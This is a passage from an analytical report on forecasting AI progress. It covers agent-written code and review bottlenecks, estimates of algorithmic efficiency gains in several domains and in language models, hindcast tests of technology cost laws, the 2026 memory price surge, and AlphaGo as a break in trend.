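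Some of this reuse helps AI directly. The independent projects that gained contributors fastest in 2026 include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, all programs for running language models. Developers also used public code to train the models that now write code. Accumulated software could plausibly speed up AI progress in these ways, although a few widely used projects may contribute more than millions of others.

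But people also have to maintain code. They fix faults, close security holes and adapt it when other software changes. If each programmer can maintain 50,000 lines, a team of fixed size can maintain at most 50,000 lines per person, and at that limit it has no time to write more. Libraries and better tools raise the limit, and agents could raise it a great deal by doing maintenance. GitHub's automatic tool for updating outdated components had more than 30 million pull requests merged in the year to September 2026, and projects removed known vulnerabilities about twice as fast as in 2025.

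Checking new code may be the tighter limit for now. In 2025, new issues (reports of faults or requests) and pull requests on GitHub rose by 18%, while comments on them stayed flat, so each received about 15% fewer comments on average. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026) reports that by February 2026 GitHub was comparing low-quality automated contributions to a denial-of-service attack on human attention. The analyst Mitch Ashley calls the problem "verification debt" in Smith's *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (2026). GitLab similarly warns that code written in seconds is worth little if it waits hours for testing and security review, though it sells tools for that problem.

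The acceptance figures are more encouraging. In February 2026, developers merged 83% of agent-drafted pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. By September, the rate for agents had risen to 90%, while the other rate had not changed. So the people who receive this code consider most of it good enough to merge. But about 55% of commits since June came from new projects, where the person who accepts the code is often the one who asked an agent to write it, so a quick merge there is weak evidence of quality.

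Daring Fireball makes the best case that the extra code matters. It argues that people now use AI to create apps, services and libraries that nobody would have written before, so AI is adding to human work and not just replacing it. That is a real benefit, but it also suggests that the average new program is worth less than the average old one, because the new programs were not worth the cost of a programmer's time before.

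Anthropic is one of the few places where the amount of code can be compared with an estimate of progress. GitLab reports that the company's developers and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main code base in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. That is a 12-fold increase in four months. METR estimated that autumn that AI development at Anthropic had only about doubled in speed. Some of the new code may be useful only later, and agents may merge smaller changes than people do. But a forecaster who had used merged changes to measure the speed of AI research would have overestimated the acceleration several times over.

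## Algorithmic progress: Grace's six domains and later estimates for AI

Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same computing power, or the same results from less. These gains add to those from hardware, and they could continue on existing machines even if chips stopped improving.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for the research institute MIRI, collects data on algorithmic improvement. Grace reasoned that once the most intelligent minds are software, they may improve as fast as algorithms do. She wanted to know how fast existing algorithms improve, whether they do so smoothly or in jumps, and how much work each gain takes. She warned that the past might be a poor guide, because AIs doing research could be more productive than human researchers and would attract far more investment.

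The cleanest evidence comes from running an old program and a new one on the same machine, so that any difference is due to software. Where nobody had done this, Grace estimated the contribution of better hardware and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. The rest can include the effects of other changes, such as longer running times.

### Logic puzzles

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs. The organisers of a regular competition publish how long each solver takes on each problem. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. After two years, a problem took 65% as long on average, which is 19% less time each year. The yearly reduction was 13% from 2007 to 2009, when the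 organisers used identical processors in both years, and 36% from 2009 to 2011, when they also changed the hardware.

Grace's summary gives a gain of 5% to 15% a year, which is lower than most figures in her tables. Progress was faster on harder problems. Solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

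The organisers publish the problems and reuse some of them, so programmers could have tuned their solvers to familiar cases. Grace doubted that this mattered much, because she found faster progress on random problems, which are new each time. Her tables only partly support this, since solving time for random problems fell by 29% a year at the 75th percentile of difficulty but by only 12% at the 25th.

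Which problems people choose makes a much larger difference. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva published a table of solving times to show how fast SAT solvers had improved. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold speedup, though Grace could not tell how much of it came from hardware. Another problem in the table remained unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year.

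### Chess and Go

Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. To find how much of this came from hardware, Grace needed to know how many points a faster computer adds. Computer chess researchers David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one level deeper. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra level added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. Together, these estimates imply a gain of about 77 points per doubling of speed. If hardware speed doubled every two years, it would account for about 39 of the 50 points a year.

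Stronger chess programs gain less from speed. Posters on chess forums estimate that doubling the speed adds 60 rating points, but when Grace broke down the gain from a 2008 hardware upgrade at a Swedish rating list, she attributed only 0 to 30 points to doubling the processor speed. With speed doubling every two years, these figures imply that hardware accounts for between none and about 80% of progress. Grace's estimate of roughly half is a reasonable middle value, but the data barely constrain it.

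A comparison of two versions of the chess program Rybka on equivalent hardware avoids this problem. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, had a rating of 2,892, and the later Rybka 4.1 had 3,102. Grace's text gives the gap as 204 points, but these ratings differ by 210. The Elo system converts a lead of d points into an expected score:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a rating 210 points higher, the newer version would win about 77% of the points in a long match, entirely because of better software. Matching that gain with hardware would take 3.5 doublings of computer speed, or a computer about 11 times as fast, if each doubling adds 60 rating points. If each doubling adds 30, the computer would have to be 128 times as fast.

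When Grace wrote, Komodo was the best chess program running on the same number of processors as Rybka 1.1, and it was rated 256 Elo points higher. That is 37 points a year over seven years from software alone. But nearly all the progress after 2006 came in one jump in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, so the average is a poor guide to a typical year.

Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year for three decades, though this progress was also uneven. In challenge matches against strong young players, the handicap at which a computer could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all in another three. Doubling the computing power added roughly 100 Elo points for mid-strength programs and fewer for stronger ones, which is consistent with hardware and software contributing equally to the improvement. DeepMind's AlphaGo later broke the trend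 of one stone a year.

### The other domains and Grace's overall estimate

The record for factoring large numbers into primes rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. However, the processor time spent on a record had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990. Some of the growth in digits therefore came from longer runs and more spending, and Grace could not isolate the contribution of algorithms.

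For physics simulations, Grace relied on a report that argued for more large-scale simulation. Its chart shows software and hardware contributing about equally to simulations of magnetic fusion. According to the report, between 1970 and 1995 algorithms made one type of simulation of magnetic materials ten million times faster, and hardware made it a thousand times faster. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic gain is more than twice as large. Both examples probably overstate typical progress, given the report's purpose.

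Mixed integer programming is a method for finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. Successive versions of the solver CPLEX roughly doubled in speed every year from 1991 to 2007. They were apparently tested on the same hardware with 1,852 real problems.

That pace later slowed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, review a comparison by Thorsten Koch and colleagues of solvers from about 2001 and 2020. Better algorithms made mixed integer programming 50 times as fast, doubling its speed about every 3.4 years, and hardware added another factor of 20. Despite the slower pace, many problems that took more than a day in 2001 took less than two minutes on average by about 2020.

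The same review covers a "time leap" test of SAT solvers by Johannes Fichte and colleagues. Solvers from 2019 on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. This supports Grace's view that software and hardware contributed about equally.

In machine learning, Grace found shrinking gains in percentage accuracy. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences reached 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008, though the tests were not strictly comparable. The same change cut errors by about a third, and Grace notes that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other. An exception to the shrinking gains came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team achieved a 15% error rate in an image-recognition contest, while everyone else was at about 25%.

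Overall, Grace concluded that algorithmic gains had been 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains on a logarithmic scale. So while hardware improved a thousandfold, algorithms added a further factor of 32 to 1,000.

Grace considered her figures optimistic. People write about problems on which progress has been fast, and may want to promote their field. Developers also work towards whatever a benchmark measures, so speed and accuracy on a fixed test can improve faster than general usefulness. She therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems chosen early more than those chosen after they had become easier.

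### How unequal progress is across algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced the selection problem by starting from textbooks. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 "families" of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input. For example, going from n² steps to n log n steps makes a problem with a million items about 50,000 times as fast to solve.

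About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because researchers switched from a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with n to one whose number of steps grows as a power of n. The table shows how much the results depend on the size of the problem.

| Number of items, n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
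|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

These yearly rates are averages over rare jumps. An algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements on average after its first algorithm. In 1971, researchers reduced the number of steps needed to build an optimal search tree, a structure for looking up data quickly, from exponential in the number of items, n, to n³ and then to about n log n. Half a century later, nobody had found an exact method that scaled better.

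Grace's curves are smoother partly because she measured practical performance, whereas Sherry and Thompson tracked worst-case guarantees. A SAT solver that becomes faster in practice without a better guarantee counts as no progress in their data. Programmers keep finding shortcuts and better ways to use their machines between theoretical jumps. Both studies are evidence against a single rate of algorithmic progress that forecasters could apply to any problem, including intelligence.

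### Matrix multiplication: theoretical gains and practical speed

Progress on an algorithm can also stall after a long run of improvements, as it did for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81, and by 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reached 2.376. Extending that progress in a straight line would have brought the exponent to 2 in about 2003. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, but many researchers expected 2 to be achievable.

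Instead, progress almost stopped at 2.37 for decades, so anyone who had extended the trend in 1990 would have been wrong.

Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes a trillion steps with the school method and about 3 billion with an exponent of 2.376. The exponent can't fall below 2, which would give 100 million steps, so further reductions could save at most a factor of about 30 at this size.

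The exponent is a poor guide to practical speed, however. The constant factors in the Coppersmith–Winograd method and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. For example, a method that takes a million times n^2.376 steps would beat the school method only when n exceeds about 4 billion, and such a matrix has more than 10¹⁹ entries. Matrix multiplication is unusual in this respect. In the algorithm families whose constants Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct, the constants had not generally grown as the exponents fell.

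Engineers can make practical gains without a lower exponent by reducing the constant factors, and AI developers can do so by designing networks that need fewer multiplications. "Mixture of experts" networks, for example, use only some of their parts for each piece of text.

### Measuring progress in neural networks

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) was the first well-known measurement of algorithmic progress in modern AI. Its reference point was AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team won in 2012. According to Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular image classifiers and measured how much computing power each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving of the required compute every 15 months.

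In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu replaced the single target with a statistical model of a hundred image classifiers. They found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of computing power every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

For language models, Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and two standard collections of text, one from Wikipedia and one mostly from newspapers. Their method starts from a scaling law, an equation for how a model's errors fall as it grows:

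L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L measures how badly the model predicts the next word, N is the number of adjustable parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues then assume that better algorithms make each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, by a constant percentage. They estimate those percentages from the data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two gains combine:

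1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

Each T is a doubling time. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version of the study gives a much wider 90% interval, from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

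The central rate, a 2.7-fold gain a year, is faster than Grace's findings would suggest. Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Computing power per dollar for AI chips has grown by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI, and a 2.7-fold gain is about two and a half times as large as that on a logarithmic scale. Still, growth in computing power contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement of language models, because developers greatly increased their spending on it.

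Neither text collection shows how well a model solves problems or writes code. To measure these broader abilities, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They gave every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D, and assumed that the score depends on the difference between them:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

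A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and s determines how quickly scores rise as capability exceeds difficulty. The method puts old and new models on one scale because tests of different difficulty include some of the same models.

To separate algorithms from computing power, the study then assumes that C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k from three families of Llama models, within each of which Meta used the same methods at different sizes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

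e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is very large, from no saving to 50-fold a year, mainly because k is hard to estimate. The first two Llama families imply savings of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. A lower k attributes less of the improvement to computing power and more to algorithms.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by building small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total saving to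 less than 100-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold in the language-model estimate for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in two changes that help more as training runs grow. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, to transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. If errors above the unavoidable minimum fall as C^(−a) with the old design and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is compute and b is greater than a, then the saving grows with scale:

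saving ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the saving is constant. In the experiments, transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The other change was the "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more training text.

Extrapolation to 2023 training runs suggests that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by about 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and 88% of it on a logarithmic scale comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale. For small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade in which Moore's law would give 32-fold.

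If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention is growth in computing power. Compute in notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this growth would increase the measured advantage of transformers over LSTMs by 63% a year even if nobody invented anything. When the same models are compared with an ordinary transformer, they show a one-time twofold gain from mixture of experts and no growth after that. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the reader knows which older algorithm was used for comparison.

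The long extrapolation is a serious weakness in the evidence. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of a large training run in 2023. An earlier version of the study estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold, twice the current figure. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling up LSTMs than transformers, so better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

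The older data don't contradict them. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the benefit of scale changes over time or between designs, and these predicted new data almost as well as the equation they chose. Spread over the same eleven years, the two totals also imply similar rates, about 2.5-fold and 2.1-fold a year. The dispute is mostly about where the gains came from, and so whether they would continue if computing power stopped growing.

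*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the problem to how researchers measure algorithmic progress. They usually count any improvement that computing power does not explain, much as economists measure productivity. If some algorithms work only at large scale, this remainder includes gains that required more compute. In the extreme case, a large advance in algorithms would bring no further benefit until developers had enough compute to use it.

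### The latest estimates and why they differ

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, lists three estimates with similar halving times, each based on a different kind of evidence. The language-model study gives 8 months, a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives 6 months, and the falling price of running AI models gives 7.5 months. The similarity could be a coincidence, since training a model cheaply and running it cheaply are different achievements.

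Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates. He gives half the weight to the one based on prices, because he wants to know how many automated researchers a given stock of chips could run. For that estimate, Gundlach and other colleagues tracked the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that this cost fell 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Tadepalli's weighted combination of the four estimates gives a continuous rate of 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year.

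At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a trend line through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The table compares all the estimates, with halving times converted to yearly gains.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
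| Epoch AI | Compute for image classification, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | Compute to predict text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute relative to LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 38 tests | Compute to reach a capability score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute to match earlier models, 2023–2025 | – | 16 to 60 |
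| Price study, in Tadepalli | Cost of running open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Tadepalli, combined | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one, probably explains part of the difference. The small model looks very efficient because its training compute leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Distillation lets developers match an existing capability with little compute, but reaching a new one takes more. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their benchmark study for this reason. A trend line through the models with the least training compute would tend to include them.

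Prices are also an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli notes that the unadjusted price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, which shifts the cost from running the model to training it.

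Better data are another source of measured progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) suggests that Llama 2 would probably do better than the newer Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so a developer who replaces such training text with material closer to what the tests cover gets a more "efficient" model without a better algorithm. The essay also points out that two data-labelling companies each had revenues of around $1 billion, largely from AI developers.

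This argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, though the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. Those figures exclude the specially written and labelled data that the labelling companies sell.

The choice of test also determines which inventions count. Measuring progress by word prediction misses most of the benefit of techniques applied after the main training run. Epoch AI's list of work on *AI software progress* says that it estimated in 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same estimate as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. But reasoning models also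 cost much more to run, and a measure that counts only training compute leaves this out, so the improvement looks like a pure gain in efficiency.

The scale-dependent part matters most for a forecast. Tadepalli combines four estimates, one of which counts only the scale-independent gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study, about 9% a year. Over five years, his combined rate would make AI about 100 times as efficient, while the scale-independent rate alone would make it 1.6 times as efficient.

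## How well technology trends have predicted the future

Premise 2 of the forecasting argument is that a trend will continue at its old rate. Researchers can use hindcasting to check how often this held in the past. They take an old series, hide the later years, forecast them from the earlier ones and compare the forecast with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole series, because someone who fits a curve already knows how the series ends.

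### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each series covers 10 to 39 years. They compared six proposed laws:

| Law | What the unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore's law, generalised | Time. Cost falls by the same percentage every year |
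| Wright's law | Cumulative production. Cost falls by the same percentage with every doubling of the total ever made |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard's law | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus's law | Time and cumulative production |

Theodore Wright proposed his law in 1936, after studying aircraft production. The usual explanation for the falling costs it describes is that manufacturers learn by doing, so total output is a rough measure of their experience. Under Goddard's law, costs fall because of economies of scale instead.

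Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was nearly as accurate but did slightly worse at long horizons, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits random noise as well as the trend.

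Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast them. Computer hardware improved faster than the other technologies, but its costs followed the same kind of curve.

### Why Wright's and Moore's laws are hard to tell apart

With c as unit cost, x as cumulative production and t as time, the two laws are

Moore: c = c₀e^(−at)

Wright: c = Bx^(−w)

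If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = x₀e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

c = Bx₀^(−w)e^(−wgt)

Under Wright's law, a technology's unit cost is proportional to its cumulative production raised to the power −w. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, unit cost falls exponentially at rate wg, which is Moore's law. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in nearly all the series that Nagy and colleagues studied, so both laws fit.

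Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, report that cumulative production of solar modules grew at a continuous rate of 0.318, or 37% a year. They estimate the experience curve's exponent, w, at 0.38, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23%. Multiplying 0.318 by 0.38 gives 0.121, which is also the continuous annual rate at which the price fell.

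Large swings in cumulative production would make it easier to tell Wright's law from Moore's law, but a running total smooths out yearly changes. For DRAM, the working memory of computers, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.25 for annual production and 0.13 for cumulative production. When Lafond and colleagues tested forecasts for 51 technologies against past data, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they gave it the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

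Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. If the annual output of solar modules stayed flat for ten years, Moore's law would imply a 70% fall in price, and Wright's law a fall of a little over 40%. If Wright's law also holds for AI chips, computing power per dollar will improve more slowly once chip production levels off.

The historical data can't show which law is right. Lafond and colleagues also point out that causation may run the other way, since lower prices lead people to buy more.

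### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to be. With y as the natural logarithm of cost, their model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology. The random shock n(t) has standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

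The more common approach treats the data as a straight line plus noise, so the cost is expected to return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so shocks accumulate. If a fire at a factory raises the cost by 20%, every later forecast is 20% higher too.

To forecast T years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and extend that drift from the latest cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

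- Future shocks push the cost off course. Each has a variance of K², so T of them add TK².
- The estimated drift is imprecise. Its variance is K²/m, and extending it over T years multiplies the error by T, which adds T²K²/m.

The total is

variance of the forecast error = K²(T + T²/m)

Future shocks cause most of the error until T equals m, and the imprecise drift causes most of it after that.

Suppose that K is 0.15, about the value for solar modules, and that a forecaster with 15 years of data looks ten years ahead. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/15), or 0.61. Since y is a logarithm, the true cost should be within a factor of e^0.61, or 1.8, of the forecast about two-thirds of the time, and within a factor of 3.4 (two standard deviations) about 95% of the time.

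These ranges are too narrow if shocks in consecutive years tend to go in the same direction, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by carrying over part of each year's shock to the next:

n(t) = v(t) + θv(t − 1)

The v terms are independent, and θ sets the size of the carry-over. Their preferred θ of 0.63 raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.61 to 0.82. The table shows the effect at other horizons, still with a K of 0.15 and 15 years of data.

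| Years ahead | Factor at one standard deviation, independent shocks | Factor at one standard deviation, θ = 0.63 | Factor at two standard deviations, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 16 |

### How well the formula worked

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of cost data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected if shocks were independent. Allowing shocks to be correlated over time, with θ = 0.63, removed most of this gap.

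Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match the errors, so the match doesn't confirm it independently. Their direct estimate from the cost series was only 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Still, adjusting one number would not have produced a good fit at 20 horizons if the errors had grown very differently from what the model predicts.

Two other results are relevant to premise 2. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used longer records, up to the 16 years they tested, as one would expect if drifts are fairly stable. But at horizons beyond 11 years, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

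Technologies that improve quickly are harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DRAM, for example, became 36% cheaper in a typical year and had a K of 0.38.

This relationship allows a rough forecast for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, their performance per dollar grew by 49% a year between 2016 and 2025, which suggests a K of about 0.32. If that trend continues, performance per dollar will grow sevenfold from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. With nine years of data and a θ of 0.63, the range at one standard deviation is 2.3-fold to 24-fold.

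Expert judgement has often done badly too. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) checked the "breakthrough technologies" that *Technology Review* magazine picked between 2001 and 2005 with advice from experts. Of the 33 that were specific enough to assess, only four had sales above $10 billion by about 2015. The magazine missed eight other technologies that passed that mark, including smartphones and cloud computing. But predicting which technologies will succeed is harder than extending the cost trend of a technology that has already succeeded.

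### Trends that slowed or reversed

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, collects exceptions to Kurzweil's statement that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. One is clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, which stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry roadmap to project clock speeds to 2016, and actual speeds fell far short.

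Chipmakers continued to add transistors by putting several processors on one chip, so computations per dollar kept growing exponentially in the data available to Muehlhauser and Rieber. This partly supports Kurzweil, who usually emphasises price-performance, but programs that cannot split their work across processors gained much less.

Growth in memory capacity slowed more gradually. In a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser and Rieber, John Hennessy and David Patterson write that the capacity of new DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. A forecaster who extended the original trend from 1998 to 2010 would have predicted a 256-fold increase, but the actual increase was 32-fold.

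The cost per gigabyte of hard drives had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat, at least until Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote about them. Companies that had set their own prices expecting storage to keep getting cheaper struggled. Because hard drive prices did not quickly return to the earlier trend, a random walk describes this episode better than an exponential trend plus noise.

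In 2026, AI itself caused a much larger break. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, demand from AI data centres raised the world's third-quarter DRAM revenue to 369% above that of a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold. *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reports that the shortage had spread to virtually all types of memory by June, after starting with high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive kind used with AI chips.

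Given the drift and volatility (K) that Farmer and Lafond estimated for DRAM, a 4.5-fold price rise in one year is about five standard deviations from the trend and has a probability of less than one in a million under their model. Part of the rise may come from a shift towards more expensive types of memory. Even so, the model assumes normally distributed shocks and clearly underestimates the risk of extreme ones. Farmer and Lafond had found little sign of this problem in their data.

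The shortage also weakens the link between spending and computing power. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the capital spending of large cloud companies will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of that spending will grow from 47% to 68%. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by about 9% in 2027. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, so the shortage may ease, but anyone who uses the old prices to convert planned spending into computing power will get too high an estimate.

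### AlphaGo and the trend in computer Go

Progress can also be faster than a trend predicts. In Grace's data, Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

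AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate which player was winning, so it could search far fewer positions. On a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, after giving it four free moves at the start. On the rating scale Silver and colleagues use, winning 77% of games is worth nearly one more stone, so AlphaGo was four to five stones stronger than Crazy Stone. That lead equals four to five years of progress at the earlier rate of about one stone a year. A version that ran on many machines was about one stone stronger than the single-machine version.

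This was a clear jump, but some of it came from hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, estimates that with one graphics chip instead of eight, the single-machine version would have been only slightly stronger than its best rivals. He adds that DeepMind's team of 15 to 20 people was much larger than those behind earlier Go programs, and that rival programs had also begun to improve quickly with neural networks.

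Brundage also found that extrapolation had done better than some experts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was one year off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had thought it would take another decade or so. But one good forecast is weak evidence for a method. Progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, so a forecaster who updated the trend in 2014 might have done worse.

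### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts searched the history of technology to find out how common such jumps are. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about 90 suggestions from the public and their own searches, then looked for data on the most promising ones. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

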